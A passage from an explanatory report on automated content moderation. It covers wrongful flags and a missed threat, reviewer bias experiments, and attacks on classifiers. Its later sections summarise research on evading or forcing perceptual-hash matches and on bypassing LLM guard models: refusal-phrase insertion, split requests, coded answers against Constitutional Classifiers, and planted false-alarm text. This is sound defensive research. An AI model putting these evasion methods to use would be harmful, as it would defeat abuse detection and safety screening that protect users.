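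German prosecutors also received useless reports in which the software had identified the pictures correctly. In 2024 intruders hijacked accounts on several social networks and used them to post child abuse material. Automated detection flagged the posts, and the account holders' names reached ZAC NRW, the central cybercrime unit in North Rhine-Westphalia. The unit's head, Markus Hartmann, told Wilde for her article in Internet Policy Review that its prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people named had done nothing wrong.

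The mistake in these 2,300 cases was to assume that whoever owned an account had also posted what appeared on it. The pictures did show abuse, so the flags would count as correct in an ordinary test of the classifier, and a reviewer who checked only the pictures would have confirmed every one.

Thirteen prosecutors handle this work. In 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, or roughly 1,140 each. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year would have less than an hour and a half for each investigation. Somebody had to read each of the 2,300 referrals before dropping it. Assuming this took a prosecutor half an hour per referral, the hijackings used up about 1,150 hours, more than two thirds of one prosecutor's year.

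A platform could have caught some of these cases much earlier. When the flag arrives, it already has the login records, which can show whether someone had just entered the account from an unfamiliar device or country. A prosecutor may first have to request those records. The platform can't take a user's word that they were hacked, because a guilty user would say the same thing, but it can check the claim against the records. Better account security would also prevent some of the hijackings.

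Lauren Anderson's experience in Denver shows what can happen when the platform doesn't make that check. She told Denver7 that Meta emailed her about a login to her Facebook account from New York while she was asleep in Colorado. Within hours, Meta permanently disabled the account, even though it had noticed the suspicious login. Her appeal failed almost immediately.

Anderson, who had at one point earned more than $5,000 a month through social media, then investigated the ban herself with her husband. They downloaded her account data, and he found logins from several unfamiliar addresses. They also found signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during what looked like an identity check. Meta had included this material in the download. Denver7 heard only her side, but a reviewer should have seen this kind of evidence before the ban.

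### Google and the fathers' medical photos

Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia can decline to investigate, but they can't restore an account. The San Francisco police couldn't restore Mark's account either, though they cleared him after Google's classifier flagged his medical photos and Google's staff confirmed the flag. Mark considered suing Google but gave up when he learned that it could cost about $7,000.

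The New York Times found that almost the same thing happened to a second father, in Houston, that month. A paediatrician had asked for pictures of his toddler's infection, and an Android phone had backed them up to Google. As in the first case, the police cleared him and Google refused to restore his account. He was buying a house at the time and lost access to the email address he had given his mortgage broker.

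The two cases are so similar that they suggest a review process in which staff judged the picture without learning why the parent had taken it, rather than one employee's mistake. Police in both cities did work that a message from the doctor might have made unnecessary, and their findings did not change Google's decision.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A wrong label can also cost people public funding. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship and museums, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholarly associations sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. According to the court record, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel.

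One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit in 120 characters. He testified that he had not given the model a definition of DEI. One project that ChatGPT labelled as DEI was a museum's new heating and cooling system, on the reasoning that better preservation would give diverse audiences greater access to the collection.

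The words "at all" effectively set a very low threshold. Almost any project in history or literature has some connection with a group of people, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have flagged a great many grants. Asking about each project's main purpose would probably have produced fewer flags. The short limit also left the model little room to express doubt or weigh one aspect of a project against another.

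It would be hard to calculate a false-positive rate for these labels, because nobody had defined what a correct label was. Labeling the museum's heating system as DEI looks like an obvious mistake, but whether the label is wrong for a book about the civil rights movement depends on how DEI is defined. Without a definition, two careful reviewers could disagree about hundreds of grants.

People reviewed ChatGPT's answers before grants were cancelled. The DOGE staff also searched the descriptions for particular words and drew up their own lists, so it is unclear from the record how many grants ended because of ChatGPT. NEH employees, who knew the projects and had the expertise to correct a label, had assessed many of them differently, but the DOGE team had the final say.

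In July 2025 the court, citing free speech, temporarily blocked the terminations for members of the Authors Guild, one of the groups that sued. Grant holders meanwhile lost funding for work they had already begun and had to go to court to find out how the government had chosen their grants for termination.

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account led to the opposite kind of failure. In June 2025, the company's abuse-detection tools flagged an account over content about gun violence. Employees reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. They also discussed alerting the Canadian police, and some wanted to, but the company decided that the account didn't meet its standard for a report, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

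On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

The classifier and the reviewers had both recognised the content as a violation, so a test of either would count this account as a success. The false negative came at the next step, when OpenAI judged how dangerous the person was. The ban did little to reduce the danger, because it took one account from the attacker and did not alert anyone outside the company.

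A report from OpenAI might not have prevented the attack, and nobody can establish what the police would have done with one. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once taken guns that they later returned. Officers could have connected a report with this history, which OpenAI's staff did not have.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police and says that it would have reported the account under the new ones. The change works like lowering a threshold, except that the police have to check the extra false alarms. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the owners are planning an attack. If it reports only the 20 most alarming accounts, and one of the two is among them, the police receive 19 reports about harmless people and miss one attacker. If it reports all 1,000, they receive both attackers'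 names among 998 others. At two hours each, those other reports would take about 2,000 hours to investigate, and police might visit the people named in them because of a novel or a joke.

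## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes

Google's staff confirmed the software's flag on Mark's photos, and a moderator apparently upheld Ryan's ban before Instagram restored his account. These cases can't show whether the software's verdict swayed the reviewers or whether they would have made the same mistakes alone. To test this in an experiment, researchers can establish the right answer beforehand and show the verdict to only some participants.

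### Automation bias

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, causes two kinds of error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

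Moderators can leave a harmful post unchecked because the classifier passed it, or remove an innocent one because the classifier flagged it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) warns that moderators who see a tool's scores may default to its recommendation even when the tool removes too much.

But a machine's advice also corrects some of people's mistakes, so its net effect could be positive or negative. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combined systems. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation.

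| People and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the last two rows. On its own, the AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. In classifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI.

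If Meta's language models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, as the company claims, these results suggest that giving reviewers the final say on every post could make decisions worse on average. A reviewer might still be the better one to decide a particular case, since they may have context that the software lacks.

### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage scans for a target. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 30 percent when one bag in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

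Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection. It interrupted the ordinary work with bursts in which targets were frequent and participants learned whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target (g = −1.80). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. Inattention may also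 contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants with targets at 10 and 50 percent prevalence, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

In a moderation queue, innocent items may be the rare ones. Google's reviewers, for example, rejected about one in 183 hash matches in the EU in 2024. After confirming 180 matches in a row, a reviewer may need unusually strong evidence to reject the next.

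In the closest test of whether reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes, 57 students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the results. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones. When 90 percent were cancerous, they wrongly labelled more than half of the healthy cells as cancerous. A review queue in which 90 percent of flags are correct has the same proportions, with healthy cells corresponding to wrongly flagged users.

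Caruso and colleagues found that this effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right. Moderators often work without that feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and widen the rare category to include doubtful examples. A moderator who did this would clear too many flags. The direction of the bias in a real queue is therefore hard to predict from laboratory results, and an operator would have to measure it.

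### Tests with moderators

Professional moderators did better than one might expect from the cockpit studies. For *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 English text posts. The moderators saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled. To simulate a classifier's mistakes, the researchers made sure that 10 percent of the posts broke no rule and that another 10 percent broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

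The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, even for these two groups of posts. The highlighted words made moderators 7.4 percent faster, and the general rule made no difference to their speed. These moderators knew the policy well and were instructed to judge the post, not the explanation. Their accuracy without explanations ranged from 73 to 92 percent, but the researchers measured it against labels from crowdworkers, who may have been wrong more often than the professionals.

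In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), fifty participants judged real disputes between customers and merchants on the Chinese review platform Dianping, and one group also saw suggestions labelled as AI output. Participants without suggestions showed five biases towards the more powerful side. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but amplified one and introduced another. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, based on real moderators' judgements, so the advice was good and the experiment can't show whether participants would have caught bad advice.

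*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) rechecked posts from Bluesky, which moderates with both software and people, and gives some idea of the mistakes that remain. Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7 percent of the moderated posts unsafe, so they would have left about one in six alone. They also judged 2.7 percent of a random sample unsafe. Some of these differences could reflect a different reading of Bluesky's rules, and the figures don't separate the software's mistakes from the moderators'.

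### Comparing review designs

A platform could hide the classifier's score from reviewers to reduce automation bias, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with gains when participants learned the correct answers afterwards, and with losses when they did not. The reanalysis compares different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the pattern. Hiding the score also leaves the most important clue in place, because reviewers working through a queue of flagged items know that each one was flagged. The platform would have to mix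 in unflagged items to remove that clue.

There is better evidence for asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than explanations alone did, but participants liked them less. Content moderators would also need time to make a second decision on every item.

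Some evidence suggests that people are more careful when they expect to give reasons. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated their cockpit task for *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) and told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. This is an indirect test of written reasons, because the effect came from expecting somebody to question the decision. Choosing a policy from a drop-down menu might not have the same effect.

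Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers protect against individual slips, but not against a bias they share. If each reviewer judges an innocent item correctly with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is higher than *p* only if *p* is above one half. If each reviewer is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time. Epping and colleagues saw this effect when cancerous cells made up 90 percent of the blood cell images. A majority vote of seven students mislabelled healthy cells more often than individual students did.

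Their second experiment tested a way around the problem, with 290 people on a medical labelling app. Only 20 percent of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and told participants the answer after each one. In one version 20 percent of these known images were cancerous, and in another 50 percent were. The 50 percent version reduced misses and increased false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together.

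Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and this let the researchers correct the answers afterwards:

ln[*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)] = α × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] + β

Here *p* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected one, and the researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. In one example, the group rated some images 29 to 43 percent likely to be cancerous, but about 75 percent of them were, so the formula moved many of them above 50 percent. With feedback at 20 percent, nine people's combined yes-or-no answers missed about 28 percent of the cancerous cells. After the researchers corrected both the individual and the combined probabilities, the group missed about 9 percent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the healthy ones.

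A platform could use known innocent posts in the same way, to test reviewers and give them feedback. Moderation teams use known cases to check quality, a practice that TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* calls reverse quality sampling. The cases have to look like ordinary work, and old ones may not resemble what reviewers see now. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image.

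Platforms can also save reviewers' time by sending them only uncertain items. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, then weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. This gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty. But reviewers never see a confident mistake under this design. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes the same gap in a system for Korean hate speech, where people saw a post only if three language models disagreed. If all three made the same mistake, no later step could correct it. Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous decisions would show how often this happens, but it wouldn't correct mistakes outside the sample.

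### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can give a second opinion on every flag at low cost, and on simple tests it agrees closely with human labels. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models in September 2026 on short English statements written to probe hate speech detection. Each model's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful statements it flagged and the share of harmless ones it passed) was above 95 percent.

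AI moderators often do worse on less artificial material. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that they did well on synthetic hate speech but noticeably worse on some sets of human-labelled posts. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos, and the reviewers scored higher in every category. The study came from Zefr, a company that checks videos for advertisers. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and professional reviewers also supplied the labels, which may have favoured the humans.

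A classifier can be highly accurate overall and still consistently miss one kind of content. Two of the models that Wang and Song tested missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' written reasons showed that they applied different standards. For example, they typically treated a statement as an attack on a group when it named trans people, but as personal dislike when it named women. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Any one reason would have looked plausible on its own, and the researchers saw the inconsistency only when they compared the reasons for matching sentences.

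All four models also failed on the same statement 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared failures involved abuse of an individual, which the models classified as hate speech but the benchmark did not. These were false positives by the benchmark's definition, and a second model would have confirmed them. They could also be seen as a difference in how hate speech is defined, but a second model would still not help a user whose post was removed under the broader definition.

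Models from different companies also make similar errors outside moderation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These figures don't apply directly to moderation, where there are often only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must give the same one.

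The reviewing model's ability also matters. In the checking tasks of *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which did not involve moderation, the strongest reviewers scored about 32 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Lightweight reviewers scored 24 to 27 percent, no better than the baseline of 27.1. Using a different model also introduced new errors, such as reporting that a real software feature didn't exist because it was unfamiliar. Unlike a hash matcher, a language model can follow instructions in the content it reviews, which gives an attacker a way to influence the review.

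### Time, language and disturbing material

The Snapchat moderators spent an average of 18 seconds on a post. Without explanations, the fastest averaged under 7 seconds and the slowest 45. At 18 seconds each, reviewing the 480 million false alarms in the Microsoft example would take about 1,500 full-time reviewers instead of 5,000. But the Snapchat posts were short texts, and the moderators didn't have to read a conversation or look through an account. Eighteen seconds is probably too little to establish why a parent photographed a child's infection.

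There may also be too few moderators who can read the language of a post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) modelled a queue in which moderators first saw the tweets that ranked highest on predicted hatefulness and early engagement combined. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Without human review, the software either removed a lot of harmless content or missed much of the hate. Many of the tweets it scored highest were rude but did not attack a protected group.

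According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, not that the software deleted 77 percent of nonviolent posts. EFF also says that labelled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain errors, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages. A second reviewer or model trained on the same labels could repeat the errors.

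Closer scrutiny can also mean longer exposure to disturbing material, which the contractors in Kenya said had harmed them. *HateBuffer* (2025) alters hate speech on the screen to protect the moderator. Softer wording could spare moderators some distress, but whether a post breaks a rule may depend on its exact words, so they would sometimes still need the original.

### From the laboratory to the queue

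Experts can establish the right answers for blood cells and baggage scans, but reviewers of political satire may disagree even with unlimited time. A mistake in real moderation can also harm a user far more than a mistake in an experiment harms a participant. Nearly half of the Snapchat moderators said that the test posts differed from their usual work.

Even so, the laboratory results are a reasonable guide to which problems an operator should look for. The low-prevalence effect has appeared with many kinds of images and in trained professionals, so moderators are probably susceptible too. The size of the effect is much less transferable. Most of the low-prevalence tests that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets at 2 to 5 percent, a higher rate than that of rejected hash matches at Google. The tests also often gave feedback that a moderator wouldn't receive. The averages from Vaccaro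 and colleagues come from experiments that predate today's models. If the models have improved and the reviewers haven't, more tasks may now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

### Green's and Elish's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, for reasons such as automation bias. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Having a supervisor makes the system look safe enough to adopt, although nobody has shown that the supervisor can catch its mistakes.

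In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and so protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft whose instruments were giving confusing readings. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the design that had put them in this position. A moderator who confirms a false flag after 18 seconds, without seeing the user's explanation, is in a similar position if the company blames the mistake on "human error".

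Neither argument shows that review can't work. People who already classified birds better than an AI became more accurate with its help. Balanced feedback and corrected probabilities greatly reduced the number of rare cells that groups overlooked. Better routing of posts to reviewers can also help. After the Oversight Board criticised the automated removal of a breast cancer awareness post, Meta made its software better at recognising such context. In 30 days in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically, according to the Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board doesn't say how many of those posts the reviewers left up.

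Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could examine both before the system went into use. For a content classifier, the experiment with innocent photos hidden in the queue could supply this evidence, if the platform's own reviewers took part at their normal speed and with their usual information. The result would also partly address Elish's concern, because a company whose reviewers had done badly in the test would struggle to blame the next mistake on one careless employee.

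## Tests of evasion and of deliberately triggered false alarms

Attackers can deliberately cause mistakes by changing a violating item so that a classifier passes it, or an innocent item so that the classifier flags it. Both attacks work because a classifier measures features that usually go with a category, such as patterns of light and dark or combinations of words. Changing those features can change the verdict, even if the picture or sentence means the same to a person.

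Image hashes are vulnerable to evasion by design, because they have to tolerate small changes. Those changes can add up until the image's hash is too far from the original's to count as a match, often before a viewer notices any difference.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate which changes to an item would affect its output most. In a black-box attack, they can only submit items and observe the results. If the system returns a hash or a score, they can tell after each attempt whether they are getting closer, but they learn much less if they see only whether a post stays up.

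### Altering a listed image

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested the scanning of pictures on users' phones before encryption. The attacker had a picture from the list of images to be detected, knew the maximum distance for a match and could obtain the hashes of any number of images, but didn't know how the hash function worked. These assumptions are realistic when the scanning runs on a phone the attacker owns, but much less so when a company hashes uploads on its own servers.

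The researchers tried to make 10,000 pictures evade each of five hash functions, including Meta's PDQ but not PhotoDNA. By making small changes across the pixels, they moved every picture out of matching range, except for one picture with one hash. At the loosest matching distance, changes they considered imperceptible were enough for 73 percent of pictures to evade PDQ and for all of them to evade the most vulnerable hash.

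The mathematics helps to explain why small changes suffice. PDQ and two of the other hashes rely on a linear step that can't enlarge a change:

‖*A*δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Here δ is the change to the picture and *A*δ is the resulting change in the output. To move the output by a distance *T*, the attacker must change the picture by at least *T*, and exactly *T* is enough if the change lies entirely in directions that the hash measures. For a distance of 1.6 and a 32 by 32 pixel picture, this comes to about 0.05 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

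Jain and colleagues also considered several defences. Accepting larger distances as matches didn't stop the attack and flagged far more innocent pictures. For PDQ, they estimated that raising the maximum distance from 70 to 90 would increase false matches on WhatsApp from about 1 million to 1.6 billion a day, out of 4.5 billion images. Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much. They made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the hashes of these versions were about as far from one another as the matching distance, so listing one version would often fail to catch another. Waiting for several matches before flagging a user failed in a simulation, because someone who sent 100 altered copies of listed images among 1,000 images was about as likely to reach the required number as someone who sent none.

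### Making an innocent image match

An attacker can also change a harmless picture until its hash matches one on the list. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), researchers had already demonstrated both evasion and forced matches against PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) argues that the earlier work on PhotoDNA and PDQ paid too little attention to how much an attacker can distort a picture and how many attempts they get. The reported success rates may not hold when distortion and attempts are limited.

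A forced match puts at risk whoever ends up with the picture. They might receive it in a chat, and their phone might back it up automatically. EU rules allow a provider to report a match with a verified hash without anyone opening the file, so the first person to see that the picture is harmless could be a police officer. A reviewer who opens the file can easily clear a picture of a flower, but at a minute each, 100,000 forced matches would take one reviewer about a year.

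To force a match, the attacker needs a listed fingerprint. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a system that keeps stored hashes encrypted and claims that this makes forced matches impossible. That claim seems too strong, because anyone who has a listed image and the hash function can compute the fingerprint. Keeping the function secret as well would prevent this, and Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study of forced matches that recommended doing so. Apple intended its second, secret hash to give this kind of protection.

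Independent researchers test hash matching on substitute databases because, as Wilde notes in Internet Policy Review, they have no access to the real one. Jain and colleagues used ImageNet, a large research collection of ordinary photographs, and removed pictures with faces. This is probably good enough for measuring evasion, which depends mostly on how the hash responds to small changes. It is less reliable for measuring false alarms, which depend on how closely people's innocent photos resemble the listed ones. The researchers found similar distances between images in a collection of dog photos, but that doesn't show how closely family photos resemble abuse images. Their lowest false-positive rate was above 200 in a million, while Microsoft's 2024 figures suggest at most 2.7 in a million if they include every automatic match. Microsoft uses PhotoDNA, a different hash with different settings,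 so the daily totals for WhatsApp can't be used to predict Microsoft's.

### Newer hashes and defences

These attacks date from the 2021 debate about Apple's plan and similar proposals. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that both simple edits and computed changes let pictures evade NeuralHash, and advised against installing it as it stood. Researchers have since worked on hashes with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, and on strengthening existing ones.

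Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested a defence called DualShield on eight neural-network hashes. One part adds random noise to the two pictures being compared, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority result. The other slightly alters the original picture before publication, which makes it harder to change later copies enough to avoid a match.

| Version | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
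|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparison only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Both parts | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The white-box attackers knew about the defence and adapted to it, which makes the results more convincing. Their evasion attempts succeeded 0.09 percent of the time with the smallest of three sizes of change to the picture, and 30.8 percent of the time with the largest, which visibly damaged the picture.

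The last row of the table is less relevant to abuse images, because a platform can't alter a picture before an offender first shares it. Altering pictures before they are shared suits a photographer who wants to find unauthorised copies. The middle row is more relevant to abuse images, and the black-box rate hardly improves in that row.

Defending a hash against evasion can also make it worse at recognising ordinary copies. With the DualShield defence, the SSCD hash missed 23.6 percent of copies with ordinary changes such as cropping or rotation, up from 0.5 percent. C-PDQ, another hash, missed no altered copies after the defence was added, but it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield. Excluding C-PDQ raises the average white-box evasion rate from 11.8 to 13.5 percent.

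### Text classifiers

Readers can see every changed word in a text, so an attacker has to disguise, reword or surround the telltale words without losing the meaning. Some Twitter spammers surrounded their advertisements with respectable-looking content. Few public tests cover platforms' own text classifiers, and the closest recent evidence comes from tests of guard models that read text.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines a shortcut that nine of these guard models may use to classify answers. An AI model's answer is harmless when it refuses a harmful request, so a guard model can learn to treat common refusal phrases as a sign of safety. The researchers inserted such phrases into harmful answers, and used neutral sentences as a control to separate the effect of the wording from that of the added text. This attack doesn't require access to the guard's code. The study counts a failure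 if any one of three phrases changes a "harmful" verdict to "harmless". This measure is appropriate for an attacker who can try several times, but it overstates the chance that a single attempt will work.

Attackers can also use text to trigger false alarms. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), the attacker inserts text into a template that the victim's software adds to every request. The guard model then rejects the victim's harmless requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as denial of service, because the user loses access just as if the service had gone down. Once someone suspects the template, they can find the text in the configuration files and remove it. Corrupting training data also triggered false alarms in the 2024 study.

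### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed tests of guard models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden area, such as chemical weapons.

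Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built, received feedback on their attempts and could earn up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would also have refused about 44 percent of Claude's ordinary traffic.

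An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons content, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. However, the human attackers who spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak had tested the prototype, so that result and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

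A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that further testing had broken the earlier design. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier checking only the answer. The new design checks the answer together with the request. It also uses a probe, a detector that needs little computing power, to examine the protected model's internal calculations and send suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more.

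| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If the final system had been as weak as the earlier design, the testers would have found about 3.7 such jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

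The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025. But when the researchers rebuilt the earlier design and set its threshold for this study, it refused only 0.073 percent of requests. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from how they set the threshold. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so not every refusal is a false positive.

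The testers who earned bounties also missed universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, which experts outside the programme found using automated tools and considerable effort.

### The cost of robustness in other guard models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0 percent on prompts from public test sets but 33.8 percent on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data, in which case the higher score partly reflects memorization.

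Some models with good detection rates raise many false alarms. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) missed 3.3 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.05 percent of harmless ones. Its precision was 99 percent because about nine in ten test prompts were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1 percent, although the harmless test prompts were probably harder to classify than ordinary requests.

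*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that the balance between missed unsafe prompts and false alarms varied widely. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58 percent of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11 percent of safe ones. The ShieldGemma models erred much more towards false alarms.

Developers can change the AI model itself instead of adding a guard. *AnchorRep* (2026) tests a defence of this kind on 500 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. Refusals fell from 18 to 10 percent for one model but rose from 23.6 to 36.4 percent for another, so developers can't assume that the defence will have the same side effects on every model. In one test against attack text computed on other models, none of 25 attempts succeeded. By the rule of thumb used earlier for hash matching, the true success rate could still be as high as 12 percent.

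### Making guard models reject harmless pictures

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made four guard models reject harmless pictures. In their scenario, an attacker publishes slightly altered photos of everyday scenes. Someone downloads one and uses it in a request to an AI service, which the service's guard model then blocks. The attacker doesn't know what the person will write, so the researchers tested each picture with ten realistic requests that they had not used to create it.

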